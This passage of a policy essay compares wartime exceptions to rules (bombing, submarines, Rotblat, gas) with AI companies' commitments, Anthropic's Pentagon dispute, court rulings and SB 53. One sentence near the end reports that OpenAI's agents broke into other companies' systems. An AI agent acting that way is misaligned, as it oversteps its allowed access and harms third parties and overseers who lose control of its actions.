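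The cases here all come from the Second World War: the British bombing of German cities, submarine attacks on merchant ships, the atomic bomb, and poison gas. They give some idea of how an exception can outlast the reason for it, but not of how often exceptions go too far. The first three are famous partly because they went so far, and historians would have written much less about a government that suspended a rule for a month and then restored it. This section includes gas because it turned out differently.

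### The bombing of German cities

At the start of World War II, Britain and Germany agreed to avoid bombing undefended cities and civilians. There was no treaty, but the understanding lasted about nine months, according to *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994). Historians still argue over whether the German raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam in that period were attacks on defended cities or terror bombing.

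On the night of 11 May 1940, a day after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. The British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany on 15 May. France surrendered in late June, so Britain began to loosen its restraint several weeks before it stood alone. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had panicked, and he did not retaliate.

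By July 1940 Britain clearly faced disaster, since France had fallen and Germany was preparing to invade. On 8 July Churchill called for an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers, without which he did not see how Britain could win. It is much less clear that only bombing could have prevented disaster.

Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that the Royal Air Force had chosen to bomb cities some twenty years before 1940. In 1918 the chief of the air staff, Frederick Sykes, wanted to bomb crowded industrial centres to destroy the workers' morale. A few years later Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the RAF between the wars, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army and "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". When ministers asked in 1940 what the RAF could do, it offered the kind of bombing it had prepared for.

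Bellamy thinks a different air force would have given Britain better options. In the early 1930s John Slessor, an RAF officer, lectured on using bombers to cut an enemy army's supply lines, and American airmen did this with great effect before the Normandy landings. The example is weaker support for his view than it seems, because in late 1940 Britain had no army in western Europe for such raids to support. But Legro notes that the bombers could have attacked Germany's preparations to invade Britain or helped in the battle at sea.

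A minor incident ended what was left of the restraint. On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the capital, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden such raids and punished the crews by sending them to the infantry. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. Five weeks earlier he had asked for a plan to bomb Berlin from 1 September, so Legro suspects that he was looking for an excuse. Churchill might have wanted the plan as a precaution in case London was attacked. Still, a raid by twelve aircraft was weak evidence that Germany had decided to destroy the city.

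The policy then became harsher as the danger receded. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to focus its attacks on the morale of German civilians, particularly industrial workers. By then the Soviet Union had held Moscow and the United States had entered the war. Rawls thought the emergency ended by February 1943 at the latest, but the raids continued for two more years. By Walzer's figures, the bombing killed more than 150,000 Germans after the end of the emergency that he thought could justify it.

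Bellamy points out that German production in July 1944 was more than three times what it had been in February 1942. This means Britain had good reason to reconsider its bombing raids, though it doesn't prove that they achieved nothing, since production might have risen even faster without them.

Legro mentions a "competency trap" that may help explain why bombing cities didn't stay exceptional. An organisation that has put years of money and experience into one method comes to see it as better than the alternatives, even when it isn't. By 1942 Britain had aircraft, crews and commanders committed to bombing cities. Stopping would have meant finding them other work and admitting that the earlier raids had accomplished less than promised.

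### Sinking ships without warning

The London Protocol of 1936 reaffirmed a rule that the naval powers had accepted in 1930. A submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. The rule was a burden because a submarine that surfaces to search a ship is exposed to aircraft and warships.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain had orders to obey the rules restricting submarine attacks, because Hitler still hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and the United States. The British government assumed the attack was deliberate and introduced countermeasures. German submariners then cited these when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. By October, Germany was largely ignoring the rules when attacking British shipping.

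Germany argued that Britain had drawn its merchant ships into the war, and the argument had some merit. According to extracts from the Nuremberg judgment on the French history site PHDN, the ships had orders to report the position of any submarine they sighted, and in October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had told them to ram submarines if they could. But the argument applied only to armed or hostile ships, and Germany also sank neutral ones in zones it had declared closed. Anthropic's emergency exception widened in a similar way, from reckless bad actors to ordinary competitors.

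Germany's survival also did not depend on these attacks when it began them. It had 26 ocean-going submarines, about a third of which could be on station at any time. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300. Legro concludes that Germany expected no significant strategic advantage from dropping the rules immediately.

The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Germany's use of similar submarine warfare had helped bring the Americans into the First World War. Pearl Harbor was a real emergency, but an order issued on the first day can't have been a last resort, because nobody had yet tried to fight within the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. American submarines continued to break that rule until Japan surrendered in 1945, long after the United States had stopped fearing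 defeat.

Dönitz stood trial at Nuremberg partly for breaking the Protocol. The judges refused to convict him for attacks on British armed merchant ships, but they considered neutral ships in the closed zones separately. They also held that a captain who could not rescue a merchant crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope", and that Dönitz's orders had therefore violated the Protocol.

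They did not punish him for it. According to PHDN's text of the judgment, they cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirming that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the day it entered the war.

Dönitz's lawyer had hoped Nimitz's answers would establish that the German attacks were legal. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes his explanation that they would show the American navy read the London rules just as the German navy did. According to the trial transcript kept by Harvard Law School, the defence also argued that the powers that met in 1930 had left out an earlier proposal to prosecute breaches as crimes.

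The judges took the Allies' conduct into account in the sentence but left the rule unchanged. This seems fair to the defendant, since the victors could not reasonably jail a man for what their own admirals had done. But it seems less likely to protect sailors, because a naval commander who reads the judgment will learn that he is unlikely to be punished for breaking a rule if the other side breaks it too.

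### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

No treaty prohibited atomic bombs in the early 1940s, but some scientists felt a personal restraint and would not have built one in ordinary times. One was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project from Britain. In an explanation quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat said he overcame his doubts by convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans.

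In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat says that he stayed at Los Alamos because the Germans might have found a shortcut to the bomb. The fear was reasonable, but towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before. So for some of his time at Los Alamos, he had no way of knowing that the emergency that had brought him there was over.

Rotblat had already begun to doubt the purpose of the Manhattan Project. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real aim of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. He wrote this about forty years later and did not claim to remember the exact words, and one general's remark doesn't establish what the government intended.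 But it suggests that at least one powerful person had a reason to continue the project whatever happened in Germany.

Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat later gave several reasons why others who shared his view had stayed. Many were curious whether their calculations were right, so they put off debating the bomb's use until after the first test. Some were willing to wait until peace returned, because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists, however, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide.

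Some scientists wanted to wait for the test before asking whether the project was still justified, but by then the bomb would exist and they would have far less influence over it. Others wanted to wait for peace, when it would be too late to influence the bomb's use in the war. Both groups could put off the question without deciding that the project was still justified, because they only had to agree that it was the wrong time to ask.

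Rotblat's departure could not prompt his colleagues to question their work sooner, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to explain it. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted on silence. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. The fact that nobody followed him is therefore weak evidence that his colleagues had weighed his reasons and disagreed.

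It also helps to write down the purpose of an exception at the start. Rotblat was there to deter a German bomb, a reason specific enough that he could tell when it had expired. Someone who had joined to help win the war, or to keep the Allies ahead in weapons, would have found no obvious point at which to leave. Rotblat didn't claim to be immune to such pressure, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

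### The gas war that did not happen

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. Britain and several other countries reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use gas first.

Most governments expected these promises to fail. Gas had been a major weapon in the First World War, and General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, believed a surprise gas attack would give the attacker a large advantage. But no European power began a gas war against another. Their restraint was limited to the battlefield, and Germany's did not come from mercy, since the Nazi government murdered huge numbers of prisoners in gas chambers.

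There was no shortage of provocations. Legro describes several incidents that either side could have treated as grounds for retaliation:

| Incident | Response |
|---|---|
| September 1939: mustard gas kills and injures German soldiers during the Polish defence of a bridge at Jaslo | The German army assumes that the Polish high command gave no such order, and stops the Foreign Ministry from publicising the attack |
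| Summer 1941: German units send five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers have mustard gas wounds | The army concedes that the Soviets may have dropped a single gas bomb, and does nothing |
| December 1943: German bombs hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, and release the mustard gas it is carrying | The Allies censor reports of the injuries and at first try to keep the accident secret |
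| Allied landing at Anzio, in Italy: a German shell hits an Allied store of chemical weapons, and gas drifts towards the German lines | The Allied commander says it was an accident, and the German commander believes him |

The number of deaths evidently did not determine whether a government escalated. After a stray raid on London killed four people, Churchill responded by bombing Berlin. When some 1,000 civilians died at Bari, many of them from contaminated air and water, the Allies tried to hide what had happened.

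### Deterrence, law and military habit

Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation for the restraint over gas, and British officials clearly felt it. When they heard in late 1940 that Italy might use gas in Ethiopia, they decided not to threaten retaliation, because failing to carry out the threat might show Germany how much Britain feared a gas war. In 1942 the army ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, partly because it thought India was vulnerable to gas attacks.

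However, deterrence should also have protected cities. Britain and Germany could each bomb the other's towns, and Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, but Britain escalated anyway. Deterrence is also a poor explanation for British conduct in 1944, when India was no longer at risk and the military chiefs still refused to accept that Japan had used gas.

The final months in Germany are harder to interpret. Facing destruction, the government had less and less to lose, but the army used scarce transport to move its gas out of the Allies' reach so that they would have no pretext to start using gas. Fear may explain part of this, since Allied bombers could have dropped gas on German cities. Legro also cites a historian's suggestion that Hitler ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers did not carry them out. If that is right, the officers kept to the limit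 after Hitler had abandoned it.

The law can't explain the whole pattern either, because treaties covered both gas and submarines, and only the limit on gas survived. But the law did affect some decisions. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* from 2,000 yards. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove him off. He reported that he considered himself "bound by international law". The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

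Legro's explanation is organisational culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. His book *Cooperation under Fire* examines the same three limits. He argues that a service tends to excuse the enemy's breaches when it dislikes the forbidden weapon, but seizes on them when the weapon fits its plans.

The German army wanted fast, mobile campaigns, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its advance. Many British army officers remembered gas as the weapon that had brought civilian chemists into their battles. The RAF did not want gas bombs to replace explosives and incendiaries, but it had spent two decades preparing to attack the enemy's homeland. The German air force had trained mainly to support armies. At sea, German submarine crews learned to hunt merchant ships, while the British navy considered this a tactic for weaker powers.

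Legro compares how well four explanations predict whether there was escalation or a serious accident in seven episodes. The explanation based on culture is correct in all seven. Those based on the confusion of battle and on Jervis's security dilemma are each correct in two. A more traditional theory of organisations, which expects all armed forces to favour escalation, is correct in three.

The theory's perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Legro knew how each episode had ended, all seven involve the same two countries, and he did not score deterrence or law as separate explanations. Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness, since an army may dislike gas because it gets in the way. Legro's account of the RAF shows how flexible the theory can be. He accepts that gas suited the RAF's way of thinking better than the army's, but attributes the RAF's lack of interest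 to the army's control of chemical weapons and the fact that gas would have competed with bombs for money. A better test would be to read the services' plans before a war and predict which limits would fail.

Even so, the theory points to evidence that anyone can gather in peacetime about what an organisation has trained and equipped itself to do. An exception seems most likely to spread when it permits those activities, as it did when the RAF bombed cities and the German navy attacked merchant shipping. By that reasoning, a company organised to release models quickly will probably find it easier to end an exception that slows a release than one that speeds it up.

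Legro recommends that governments appoint civilian experts to review military plans before a crisis, because by the time leaders have to choose, the plans have already narrowed their options. He doubts this would be easy. He writes that outsiders who spend four years in Washington and then move on sometimes have trouble getting the armed forces to obey explicit orders, let alone change their beliefs about how to fight.

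## What refusal costs and whether others follow

Legro doubted that outsiders could easily change how an armed service fights. In early 2026 Anthropic, a US military supplier, tried to keep two limits on how the military used its AI models. The government responded by ordering federal agencies and defence contractors to stop dealing with the company.

### Two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

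Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

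Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake might cause. He opposed the surveillance because AI enables new kinds that existing law does not address. A better model might be reliable enough to run weapons, but it would also strengthen his objection to surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's policy without the pause commitment took effect, Amodei met Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that his many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic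 to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

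### OpenAI signs

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These sound like the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract over. But the wording OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and required human control of autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already did. That limit gives little protection if the Pentagon changes its policy. OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance a few days later.

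TechRadar reported that hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter around the time of the deadline, asking their companies to hold the same two limits. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. In other words, they thought the companies were in an assurance game, where each would hold the limits if it trusted the others to do the same, and they tried to build that trust.

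OpenAI's agreement can support two opposite conclusions. Anthropic's refusal and the letter may have led OpenAI to ask for limits it would not otherwise have sought, or OpenAI may have accepted weaker limits to win the business. Amodei took the second view in a memo to his staff, which the press later obtained, and called OpenAI's promised "safety layer" "safety theater". He had just lost the work to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. To choose between the two conclusions, outsiders would need to know who decides whether a particular use breaks the limits, and what OpenAI may do if it disagrees.

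Some employees of OpenAI and Google, which were competing for the US government's business, went further than the letter. On 13 March they filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The case for the elected side

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon or cut off its funding, while Amodei answers to a board and shareholders. If a vendor can forbid something that Congress has allowed, part of military policy depends on people the public did not choose.

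Anthropic's limits also pose a practical problem, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

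Thayer's concession matters because Anthropic had offered to leave. The government's argument is a good reason for it to buy from somebody else, but not for making an aircraft manufacturer that also sells to the military stop using Claude to write its marketing, as Hegseth's order would have required.

The argument is also stronger for weapons than for surveillance. It assumes that voters can control their government, and a government that can cheaply watch all its citizens may become harder to control.

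If every capable vendor refused the same use, however, the democratic objection would become stronger, because the government could no longer go elsewhere and a handful of executives would be setting policy. Congress could then hold a public debate and pass a law to compel them, which seems a better remedy than a threat with a three-day deadline.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results:

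| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two judges to one |
| Afterwards | Permanent injunction | Designation in force; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

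In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage would not normally send such an email. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

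The judges in Washington deferred much more to the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that they found "ample support" for the label. The statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority focused on the effect on the product, so it did not require the government to prove a bad motive. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

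One part of the majority's reasoning could apply to any AI company. At the hearing in May, two of the judges worried that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models the Pentagon bought instead are also unpredictable, so this concern gives the Pentagon a reason to test every model but does little to justify singling out Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

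On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, however, Morse (2026) says this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

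### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Soon, one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

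However, the full measures lasted less than a month, because Lin suspended the government-wide ban and the order to contractors on 26 March. The designation under the other law stayed in force, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend it, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

That description has held up so far. In August Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $11.5 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate the company takes in the $200 million value of its Pentagon agreement in less than two days. It went public in November. We can't tell how much more it would have earned without the dispute, and Lin attributed some of its good health to her own injunction. Still, a fast-growing company with many private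 customers could afford this refusal, while a small firm that sold mainly to the military might have closed.

The government itself did not stay away entirely. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A supplier can refuse more when its product is hard to replace. This partly supports Anthropic's view that a company needs to be near the frontier to have influence, though that view is also convenient for a company at the frontier.

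### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of both uses but did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them. A government lawyer said the department meant to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The department could buy from vendors with looser terms. The refusal may also have made other vendors more careful about what they signed, but the main evidence for that is OpenAI's agreement, which is ambiguous.

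The lawsuits had a larger effect, though not entirely the one Anthropic wanted. Lin's ruling protects a company that criticises the government in public, but the later ruling makes refusal riskier for other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection could now count as a supply chain risk too. The next vendor will know that the Pentagon can apply the label without proving malice, so a cautious board may decide not to object.

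Anthropic's refusal seems inconsistent with its decision in the same week to drop its pause commitment. It had argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would gain influence. By the same reasoning, it should have accepted the Pentagon's terms, since a less scrupulous company could take the contract and Anthropic would lose its say in how the military used AI. The two decisions can be reconciled by comparing what Anthropic stood to lose. It lost one large customer by refusing the Pentagon, while a long pause might have lost it its place at the frontier. But then Anthropic keeps its commitments only when it can bear the loss, which is a weaker commitment than the language of conscience suggests.

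### Google's pledge against weapons

Google made a broader promise than Anthropic and kept it for less than seven years. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

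That October Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required government certifications. So the pledge probably cost Google something, but we can't say how much.

Google's main rivals did not follow. Microsoft and Amazon said that autumn that they would keep supplying the military, and other contractors kept working on Maven. OpenAI's terms banned military uses of its models until January 2024, but that doesn't show it was copying Google.

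On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. The new principles replaced the bans with promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

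The first of these reasons could justify redrafting the pledge even if Google had no competitors. A model that summarises documents can also summarise a list of targets, so a ban on technology whose main purpose is to injure people had become harder to apply. Google could have dealt with this by naming the uses it would refuse, as Anthropic did. The second reason, competition, was not new. Google's rivals were already willing to do weapons work when it made the pledge in 2018, just as Russia was already outside the landmine treaty when Poland joined it. Google had not made its pledge conditional on what rivals did, yet it cited competition when it withdrew the pledge.

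Google could also drop its pledge by editing a web page, without compensating anyone or getting customers' agreement. The pledge depended on pressure from the employees who had forced Google to make it in 2018. By 2025 they either had less influence or cared less about the issue, though the 2026 letter suggests that some of them still cared.

### The germs America gave up

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. It would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

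Nixon's advisers had concluded that germ weapons were of little use, because they acted slowly and unpredictably and the disease could spread to the side that used them. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. It had an interest in a world where nobody made germ weapons, because they were cheap enough for poorer countries to build. So the decision to renounce them was unilateral, but it gave up much less than renouncing a more useful kind of weapon would have.

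The US renunciation of biological weapons helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its sponsors. The treaty banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but set up no inspections.

The Soviet government then expanded its programme in secret. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

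Someone who favours matching rivals can fairly say that neither the American example nor its own signature on a treaty without inspections restrained the Soviet Union. A rival that expects cheating can also mistake sincere restraint for a trick, and the Soviets may have done so. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their programme better.

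The other side can reply that the United States lost nothing obvious by keeping its word. It suspected Soviet cheating by 1980 but did not resume making germ weapons. Matching the Soviet Union would have added little to its security, since nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. There is also little reason to think an American programme would have stopped the Soviet one, since the Soviet Union had been making these weapons while America was making them too.

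Neither side can draw very much from this case when making decisions about AI. The United States could give up the weapon because it had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and a state without them might have judged the renunciation very differently. Similarly, Anthropic still had private customers when it refused the Pentagon. A developer that stops training frontier models has no obvious substitute for them.

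### How the race to the top should work

Nixon's example did not change Soviet behaviour, but companies can influence their rivals in ways that superpowers can't, because they compete for the same staff and customers. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company which shows a responsible practice is possible attracts people who value it. The companies that lose those people then adopt the practice too.

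When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media. He also expects companies to copy published safety techniques, and public analyses of risk to improve how society oversees those companies.

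The mechanism is plausible, and good researchers are scarce enough for it to matter. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, adds that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices affected their choice, so rivals may get a false idea of what candidates want. Anthropic could test the claim by recording which practices candidates mention and checking whether rivals adopt those within a year more often than practices nobody mentioned.

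Amodei thinks a company has more influence when it is ahead, but he concedes the main difficulty, that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gets other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can also set an example, to some extent, without leading. If so, it could avoid some of the harm by not trying to lead.

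The strength of this objection depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose Anthropic's presence cuts the risk from each month of frontier development by a tenth. It may still do more harm than good if it also speeds up the field so much that society has a third less time to prepare, but it probably does more good if it brings the next dangerous model forward by only a week. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, but to know this he would have to know how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

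### What rivals have copied

Companies have copied Anthropic's safety framework, among other things. But rivals that copy a framework can also copy the decision to weaken it, as Williams and Freund feared.

A more recent commitment, on embedded evaluators, spread quickly by the standards of most regulation. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give these evaluators employee-like access, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI matched the promise, and Amodei says the White House Accord advocated similar steps.

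Companies have given evaluators less access than they promised. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. The criticism applies to the companies in general, including Anthropic. It is also what one would expect if rivals copy the visible parts of a practice and economise on the rest, since a company can quickly announce that it has evaluators, but giving them full access costs money and exposes secrets for years.

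These examples also involve less of a sacrifice than slowing down. Using an evaluator does not in itself delay a release, and a framework places little burden on a company until a model crosses one of its thresholds. The race to the top would be much more impressive if one company accepted a real delay and its rivals then did the same.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has now provided a chance to see whether others follow. On 30 November 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its work on alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei said that no security incident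 had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The loss was smaller than that, since Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, and nobody outside the company has shown that the model needed six weeks of extra work rather than two or twenty. Even so, the delay is better evidence of restraint than a statement of support for slowing down would be, because it used up time that Anthropic could have spent getting ahead.

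Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. He sees this as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

At present the 14-day wait may delay Anthropic's research very little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old one would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back just over two days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose a week, and if it would make them ten times as fast, they lose almost 13 days. The delay therefore grows as models take over more of the research. A pause for checking would be most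 useful then, but the rule will also be more tempting to drop.

No rival has clearly followed Anthropic in either step. OpenAI has paused training this year, but it did so after its own agents broke into other companies' systems, so Anthropic's example does not explain the pause. The four largest labs endorsed a slower pace in September, but the White House Accord does not require them to slow down. Anthropic's announcement is also very recent, and a company that wanted to match a six-week delay would need time to arrange one.

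The 14-day wait would be easier to copy. A rival could adopt it immediately and lose perhaps a few days of progress, and an embedded evaluator could confirm from the company's records that it was following the rule. A fair test of Amodei's theory would be whether any rival adopts the wait over the next year.

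## Rules and institutions that can hold companies to their commitments

Anthropic can shorten or drop its 14-day wait because nobody outside the company can stop it. A company may break such a promise because it would gain by doing so even if its rivals kept theirs, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because it does not trust them to keep theirs, as in an assurance game. It may also be too lenient with itself and decide that its model is safe enough, or the emergency grave enough, to justify breaking the promise. Fines reduce the temptation to break a promise but do little about this kind of honest self-deception. An inspector can correct the company's judgement, but without the power to punish may not change its incentives.

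### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

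SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but the company must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and SB 53 gave California no power to make the company keep it.

SB 53 binds a company to whatever its framework contains at the time, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eleven minutes, based on the revenue it reported for the summer of 2026. A public finding that it had broken its own rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. But because the law punishes companies for breaking promises and not for making modest ones, their lawyers have a reason to recommend promising less. A company can also put its bolder promises in a separate document. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic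 wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

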